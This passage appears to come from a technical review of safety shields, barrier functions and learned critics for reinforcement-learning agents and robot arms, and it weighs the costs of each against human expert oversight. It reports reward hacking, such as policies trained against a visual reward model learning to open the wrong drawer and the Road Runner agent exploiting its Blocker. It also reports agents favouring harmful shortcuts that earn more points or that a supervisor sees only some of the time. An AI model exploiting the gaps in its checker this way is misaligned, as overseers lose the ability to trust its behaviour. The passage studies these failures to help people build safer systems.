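This approach is harder to use with a camera, because an image-reading network may occasionally mistake a state for many others. The list of possible states can then grow until the shield permits almost nothing. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) therefore account for how often each mistake happens. They use labelled data to estimate a range for each error rate, then work out which probabilities for the true state are consistent with those ranges. If the robot is in cell 3 with a probability between 85% and 95%, and otherwise in cell 2, then "left"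 is safe with a probability of at least 85%, so a shield that requires 90% would block it.

The guarantee covers a limited number of steps and assumes that the dynamics are known. It no longer holds if the real error rates fall outside the estimated ranges, for example in fog that the labelled images did not include. The version with the guarantee was too slow for the largest test problems, and a faster version based on sampling doesn't have the guarantee.

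Both methods start from a list of states that engineers wrote. Some newer filters learn their own compressed description of the world from images, which may omit the quantity that matters for safety. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72 °C. With only a colour camera, the filter failed in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it succeeded every time.

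An ordinary accuracy test could have hidden this problem. A simple classifier correctly labelled 87% of the colour images as safe or overheated. When both groups counted equally, its accuracy was only 63%, not far above guessing.

In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill only once it had started. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, it made this mistake once. A remote expert watching the same colour video would have the same problem, while a person in the kitchen could feel the heat or pick up the bottle.

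### A harm nobody wrote down

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, uses a small puzzle in which a box blocks an agent's direct route to a goal. The shortest solution pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can get it out, and earns 45 points. A slightly longer route leaves the box movable and earns 43. The points include no penalty for trapping the box, but a hidden score subtracts 10 for it. A shield whose specification has no rule about the box would permit both routes, though a person watching might well object to the shorter one.

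Robots pose the same problem. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an arm that reaches for a dish and knocks over a glass with its forearm. A filter that guards only the gripper would not count this as a violation.

People can often recognise a harm without being able to state the rule behind it. Gallego tested whether a language-model agent could work out the rule from warnings alone. The agent planned its moves using a short written list of rules. After every few attempts, it learned which steps had been dangerous, but not why, and rewrote the list. Within one or two rounds it usually found a safe rule, such as that pushing a box from the north is dangerous and pushing it from the west is safe. Without the warnings, the agent often revised its rules to favour the harmful route because it earned more points.

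The warnings came from a program that knew the hidden score. Warnings in practice are less reliable, so Gallego added false alarms to five such puzzles. Even when half of all safe steps triggered a false alarm, the hidden score fell by only 15% on average. Real dangers still triggered a warning every time, so the agent could look for actions that triggered warnings in several attempts. The loss ranged from nothing to 59%, and was largest in a puzzle where taking a forbidden shortcut loses visible points only when a supervisor is present.

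In one puzzle, a false-alarm rate of 5% did more damage than higher rates. Gallego suspects that a few false alarms mislead the agent without showing it that the warnings are unreliable. The result could also be due to chance, since there were only three rounds of three attempts.

The experiments did not include missed dangers, which Gallego expects to be worse than false alarms. That seems right, because a false alarm conflicts with other attempts, while a danger that never triggers a warning leaves nothing to compare. The method also finds rules only for harms the agent has already caused, and the puzzles are much simpler than a kitchen or a road.

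### Why a learned critic is only an estimate

A safety critic passes an action only if the action's estimated risk is low enough, but Zhang and colleagues describe the critic in their own filter as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate. The proofs for safety values and barrier functions apply to the exact function. Wan and colleagues explain that a network approximating the function has the same guarantee only if a separate check shows that it meets the conditions of the proof.

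A critic's errors also tend to lean in the dangerous direction. Many training methods assume that the agent will take the action with the lowest estimated risk. Suppose two actions both have a true risk of 0.3, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The lower of the two estimates is 0.2 in three cases out of four and 0.4 in the fourth, so it averages 0.25. With ten such actions, the average is almost 0.2. In general, if Q(a) is the true risk of action a and ε(a) is an error that averages zero,

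E[min over a of (Q(a) + ε(a))] ≤ min over a of Q(a).

The Bellman equation then passes the low estimate back to earlier states. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in two standard methods that limit expected total cost. The critics' estimates were consistently lower than the average cost over 1,000 actual runs. Their remedy stores past unsafe states and raises the estimated cost of similar ones, which greatly reduced violations in their tests.

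A safety critic's estimates have to be accurate in absolute terms, because the checker compares them with a fixed limit. If the limit is 0.28, an action with a true risk of 0.3 passes when the critic estimates its risk at 0.25. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that errors in a reward critic's estimates do no harm as long as the critic still ranks the actions correctly.

Training data can also leave gaps in what a checker covers. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes critics that learn mainly from the actions of a cautious safety policy. If that policy never grasps a bag, the critic has hardly any data on grasping it, but must still evaluate a task policy that grasps the bag during operation.

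### How training finds the errors

A checker's error in a rare situation matters little unless training steers the policy there, as it did when the Road Runner agent learned to die in a way that its Blocker failed to recognise. Wan and colleagues therefore distinguish between uses of a learned judge. Its errors average out when it sorts existing recordings, but when it supplies a training reward or decides which actions to allow during operation, a single region of wrong scores can make it unusable because the policy may be drawn there.

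*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how success and failure rates changed when robots were trained with a visual reward model, a network that scores camera images of an attempt. The task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the reward was the simulator's record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error.

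The result carried over to a real robot arm. The untrained policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained on the reward model and 10.0% for those trained on task completion.

The reward model had looked reliable beforehand because, given one success and one failure, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognise. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the model scored the success higher only 54% of the time, close to chance. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored far above the average attempt, so training turned weak attempts into both successes and wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues used this explanation to predict which of three arrangements in a block-stacking task would go wrong. Stacks with the wrong block rose from 20%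 to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two.

This reward model scored success, not safety, so the experiment is indirect evidence about safety critics. The incentive is the same whenever a dangerous action that the critic misses earns more reward than a safe one.

Engineers often add a margin for error to a learned checker, chosen to cover, say, 95% of its errors on test runs with known outcomes. Wan and colleagues note that the 95% holds only if later runs come from the same distribution as the test runs, and that training a policy against the checker changes that distribution. *When World Models Lie* (2026) keeps adjusting the margin during operation by comparing each predicted state with the one that follows, and judges safety by the worst state within the margin. This method can respond only to errors that show up in the comparison, so it might miss errors involving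 a hidden temperature.

### A permitted action can still be a bad one

A vehicle that never leaves its parking space always satisfies the rule against hitting the wall. When the vehicle has to brake, a perfect filter allows every safe braking rate, including uncomfortable ones. This separation of safety from performance is deliberate, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the specification as independent of the agent's learning objective.

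Agarwal's results show that a filter can make an arm safer without making it better at its task. In one simulated test, a hazard moved 30 centimetres during the task and then stayed put. The filter cut the share of runs with a collision from 46.0% to 22.4%, while the share of completed tasks fell slightly, from 67.6% to 64.6%.

A person who takes over from a policy can improve both its safety and its performance on the task. Wan and colleagues describe HIL-SERL, a system in which an operator corrects a real robot while it learns, and the corrections go into the training data. The robot reached near-perfect success at precise handling tasks within a few hours. A checker's overrides can teach a policy to avoid danger, but they show it a better way of doing the task only by chance.

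### Expert and checker compared

| | Expert | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen harms | Can object to a harm that no rule mentions, if it is visible and the expert notices it | Misses every harm outside the specification |
| Consistency | Judgements differ between people, and long sessions add mistakes | Usually treats the same input the same way, including when it is wrong |
| Speed | About 0.8 seconds per judgement in the Pong experiment | About 2 milliseconds for Agarwal's filter, but 0.39 seconds for Zhou and colleagues' optimiser |
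| Coverage | Only what happens while the expert is watching | A shield covers every state in its model, however rare, and nothing outside it |
| Task skill | Can show a better way to do the task | Supplies a safe action, which may be useless for the task |

An automated checker applies the same rules every time, which can help or harm. A policy in training can exploit the same gap in those rules thousands of times, while a person may notice the problem after the second time. But once engineers find the gap, they can close it in every copy of the checker, and the corrected checker won't return to the old mistake as a tired person might.

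Wan and colleagues find that the judgements closest to what people want are the most expensive to get, and they regard human judgement as the closest. They add that studies report the human judges' error rate far less often than they report how well a program agrees with those judges. Experts are plausibly better than automated checkers at noticing unforeseen harms, as the Road Runner and box examples illustrate, but none of these experiments measured how often a person would notice such a harm.

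### Robots without a full dynamics model

A *vision-language-action* policy takes camera images and a written instruction and directly produces a robot's movements. It may have to handle thousands of different objects, and engineers rarely have a model of how all those objects behave. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, list proofs of safety for whole robot movements among the open problems. They also warn that a correct intervention can come too late if it takes too long to compute.

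In Agarwal's filter, a vision-language model identifies the object to avoid, and a program fits an ellipsoid around it. Five more ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. A control barrier function then makes the smallest change to each movement that should keep the arm's ellipsoids away from the object's. The filter needs a model of how the arm moves, but not of how the policy works or how most of the scene behaves.

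In theory, the arm never touches the object if the object stays still, the filter knows all positions and shapes exactly, the arm starts in a safe position and the filter can adjust the motion continuously. The working system meets none of these conditions fully. It estimates shapes from camera images, updates the position of a moving object only every fifth step, and approximates how the forearm follows the gripper. If no movement satisfies all the filter's constraints, the system carries out the policy's original action, because it has no certified fallback. In practice, the filter checks each step against the latest estimate of where the object is, but can't guarantee that the arm won't touch it.

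Agarwal presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee. Across six simulated conditions, the share of runs with a collision fell from 65.6% to 27.3%. In tests on a real robot arm, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs, down from 11 of 16.

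## What does it cost to build and run a checker?

An automated checker saves the hours an expert would spend watching the policy, but someone first has to write the dynamics model and the specification and provide the substitute actions.

### What the user has to write

TempestPy, the Python library in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, shows how much of this work software can take over. It builds shields for policies that train in Gymnasium, a widely used programming interface for reinforcement-learning environments. The user supplies:

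1. A model of the environment in PRISM, a language for describing systems with uncertain transitions.
2. A safety property, for example that the robot should not reach an unsafe state within 15 steps.
3. A threshold, which is the highest risk at which an action still counts as safe, such as 5%.
4. A translation function that turns each observation into a state of the model.
5. A fallback function that picks the substitute action, if the shield is to replace actions and not just list the permitted ones.

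TempestPy then calculates the risk of every action in every state, stores the results and places the shield between the policy and the environment. Users previously had to extract a table from a separate program and write the connecting code themselves.

For the robot on the six cells, the model needs one variable, two actions and the probability of slipping. The translation function only has to report the robot's cell, but a small error there can make the shield fail. If the simulator numbers the cells from 1 to 6 and the model numbers them from 0 to 5, a function that passes the number on unchanged places the robot one cell too far from the pit. The shield would then permit "left" in cell 2, which leads onto the ice.

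The toolkit generates the model automatically only for MiniGridSafe, its own collection of small grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving adversaries. It builds the model from the environment's definition, so the two match and the user needs no translation function. For other environments, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* says modelling can take considerable effort and require skills that many reinforcement-learning practitioners lack.

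Rules for a robot in continuous space take more work to write. For the robot with 23 distance readings, Kim and colleagues calculated how close an obstacle could be on each beam before a turn became dangerous. These thresholds differed from beam to beam and depended on the largest turn the robot could make in one step. Another rule limited how far the robot could move forward if an obstacle would be in its path after the turn, and moving backward needed its own version. Someone steering the robot by remote control could probably avoid the same obstacles without these formulas. Kim and colleagues list the need to write requirements that are both reasonable and realizable as a key limitation of their method.

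### A few rules instead of a model

Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, tried to reduce this labour by having the user list unsafe actions directly. Their lane-keeping test needed only two rules. The car must not steer right if it was more than halfway from the centre of the road to the right edge, and must not steer left if it was more than halfway to the left edge. When the policy broke a rule, the checker reversed the steering. The policy learned the task in 40 training runs, while one without the checker struggled to learn it at all.

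Such rules don't predict where the car will go, so they wouldn't restrict a car just inside the halfway line, even though it might already be heading for the edge too fast to recover. Politowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their checker can't prevent a failure that an earlier action has made inevitable.

Short rules can also contain mistakes. In a test where a cart had to balance a pole, the rule described in the text correctly forbids pushing the cart away from the side the pole is falling toward. But under the simulator's usual sign convention, the printed formula forbids the push that would keep the pole up. This is presumably a misprint, since the policy learned well, but the same mistake would make a working checker dangerous.

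The paper reports that the rules saved significant implementation time compared with a shield computed in advance, but it doesn't give the hours for either.

### Why the number of states explodes

A computer also has to turn the model into a checker. The grid-based method stores one safety value for every combination of the quantities that describe the system. If the grid has 100 settings for each quantity, a system with n quantities needs 100ⁿ grid points. The table's figures are based on four bytes per point and a computer that updates 100 million points a second.

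| System | Quantities | Grid points | Memory | Time to update every point once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and wall: distance and speed | 2 | 10,000 | 40 kilobytes | 0.0001 seconds |
| Car: position on a plane, heading and speed | 4 | 100 million | 400 megabytes | 1 second |
| Drone: position and velocity in three directions | 6 | 1 trillion | 4 terabytes | 2.8 hours |
| Two cars, each with four quantities | 8 | 10 quadrillion | 40,000 terabytes | 3.2 years |

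The calculation needs many such updates, because each one traces danger back by only one time step. Grid-based reachability is therefore limited in practice to about six continuous dimensions. A humanoid robot with 29 joints has 58 joint angles and speeds, so its grid would need 10¹¹⁶ points.

A coarser grid with 20 points per quantity reduces the drone's total to 64 million points. But 20 points covering 100 metres of road are about 5 metres apart, and at 15 m/s a vehicle can go from its last chance to brake to a certain crash in a single step of 1.5 metres. To stay safe on such a grid, a checker would have to round each position towards the more dangerous grid point, which would make it brake too early.

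Shields have the same problem. Politowicz and colleagues say the computation needed to build one in advance grows exponentially with the dimensions of the states and actions. TempestPy lists every state individually, which limits it to small models. Its developers plan to add symbolic methods, which can handle many states together. An engineer can also shrink the model by removing quantities that don't affect safety, but choosing them takes expertise.

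### The cost of each decision

Once a shield exists, using it is cheap, because the program only has to look up the current state. A predictive checker does its main work while the system is running. Zhou and colleagues break down the time it needs for one decision. Let t_policy be the time the policy takes to choose an action, T the number of steps the checker simulates, and t₁ and t₂ the times for the two optimisation problems. The total is at least

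- T × t_policy if the simulated run is safe,
- T × t_policy + t₁ if the simulation fails but a safe plan can still begin with the policy's action,
- T × t_policy + t₁ + t₂ if the checker has to find a replacement.

In the driving test, t_policy was 0.0003 seconds and an optimisation took 0.39 seconds on average. If the simulation covers the five seconds the car had to return to its lane, T is 167 and the times are as follows.

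| Outcome of the check | Computing time | Control periods of 0.03 seconds | Distance travelled at 8 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated run is safe | 0.05 s | 1.7 | 0.4 m |
| One optimisation | 0.44 s | 15 | 3.5 m |
| Two optimisations | 0.83 s | 28 | 6.6 m |

So even a check that finds nothing wrong would miss the deadline. Simulating 100 steps would just fit, but that covers only three seconds.

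The checker is also slowest when the policy's action is dangerous. If one decision in 100 needed both optimisations, they would add only 0.008 seconds to the average, but the car would still travel 6.6 metres while waiting for that one decision. An engineer therefore has to plan for the slowest case. These times date from 2020, and newer computers and solvers are faster, but the slowest case would have to run 28 times as fast to fit into one control period.

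To limit the wait, Kim and colleagues give their optimiser a deadline for finding the safe action closest to the one the policy chose. If it misses the deadline, a simpler search looks for any safe action, but that search has no guaranteed finishing time either.

### Checkers that learn from mistakes

Some checkers learn from the policy's own experience, which saves the work of building a model. However, the policy has to make mistakes before the checker can learn to prevent them.

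Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, learn an *automaton*, a finite map of states and the transitions between them, while the policy trains:

1. A program arranges all recorded sequences of actions and observations as a tree.
2. It merges points in the tree if what followed them was the same for long enough. A crash recorded after one of these points then counts as a warning for the others too.
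3. It computes a shield from the merged map and updates it as new records arrive.

The shield permits actions whose results are not yet known, because blocking them all would stop the policy from exploring. The user still has to specify what counts as undesired and which observations matter.

This shield reduced the number of training runs with undesired behaviour in all seven simulated tasks. In a car-racing game, the average fell by about 77%, from 180 to roughly 41. On a small grid with a second, randomly moving robot, it fell by only 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623, and the shield increased training time from 3 minutes to 76. The largest increase in any task was about two and a half hours. With a real robot, the 5,623 remaining collisions would be a bigger problem than the added time.

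The method assumes that the policy's action and the environment's response together determine what happens next. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, drop this assumption and estimate the probability of each outcome from how often it occurred. Their first shield permits every action, and the program builds a better one after every 1,000 training runs. In one maze with slippery tiles and pits, the shielded policies consistently fell into pits at first and began to reach the goal only after about 7,000 runs. Unshielded policies took about twice as long. In other mazes, where the pits were further from the best routes, the shield made hardly any difference. Tappler and colleagues say their method can't enforce absolute safety, because the agent has to experience some violations first.

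The simplest learned checker is a list of past mistakes. The checker in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) stores each catastrophic action with the state in which it happened and blocks that combination from then on. Each entry requires exactly one catastrophe, and several agents can share the list. In a simulated maze with hidden lava, ten agents with a shared list found the best policy about ten times as fast as ten agents with separate lists.

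The list can still be long because it doesn't generalise. Suppose the vehicle's distance and speed are rounded to whole metres and whole metres per second. For every speed from 1 to 30 m/s, there is at least one distance at which coasting is the fatal mistake, so a complete list would require at least 30 crashes into the same wall. Without rounding, the vehicle would almost never return to the same state, so the list would be useless.

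Someone also has to identify which action caused each catastrophe. For the vehicle, that action may come 25 steps before the crash. In the experiments, the simulator supplied this information. For real accidents, Shperberg and colleagues suggest searching backwards in a simulator or asking specialists to investigate, as they do after plane crashes. The specialists' work would then grow with the number of accidents, not the number of hours the system runs.

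### The price of too much caution

A checker can also lower reward by blocking harmless actions. Waga and colleagues' shield reduced the finished policy's average reward from 0.37 to 0.07 on the grid with two robots, and from 0.93 to 0.67 in a task where a robot had to stay on the pavement. They suspect that the merging made some useful actions look dangerous. In the other five tasks, the shielded policies earned the highest reward.

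Caution can also come from the training method. In Shperberg and colleagues' maze, reaching the goal earned 10 points and stepping into lava lost 1,000. An agent trained with a method designed to avoid rare, heavy losses learned almost never to move. An agent trained without safety measures usually learned the same behaviour, while the agent with the list of mistakes learned the best route. A checker that blocks only known dangers can therefore make a policy less cautious.

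Safety margins slow the vehicle down even when the checker works as intended. With walls visible from 60 metres, the checker allowed the vehicle to drive at up to 24 m/s. If engineers make it assume braking at 4 m/s² instead of 5, in case the brakes are worn, the limit falls to about 21.5 m/s. Every 100-kilometre journey at the checker's limit then takes about eight minutes longer, whereas engineers do the modelling work only once.

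### An illustrative break-even

Suppose, for illustration, that a checker takes 500 hours of engineering, that engineers and overseers cost the same per hour, and that the checker and the expert's labels would prevent the same accidents.

Labelling for the untrained Pong policy took 4.4 hours, so building a checker for that one task would take over 495 hours longer. The checker would save time overall only if it replaced at least 114 labelling jobs of that size. For the careful Pong policy, collecting the same number of examples would have taken about 2,667 hours, and the checker would save 2,167 of them.

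The break-even point lies between these cases. With 0.8 seconds per judgement and 120 examples of catastrophic actions, the two costs are equal when

0.8 × ρ × 120 = 500 × 3,600,

where ρ is again the number of observations per catastrophic action. This gives ρ = 18,750. If dangerous actions are rarer than one in 18,750, the checker is cheaper.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the expert needed a tenth of a second per judgement, the break-even point would rise to one in 150,000, and labelling for the careful policy would take 333 hours, less time than building the checker. If an engineer's hour cost three times as much as an overseer's, the original break-even point would move to one in 56,250. The checker's savings also have to cover computing and the work of updating the model whenever the brakes, sensors or safety rules change.
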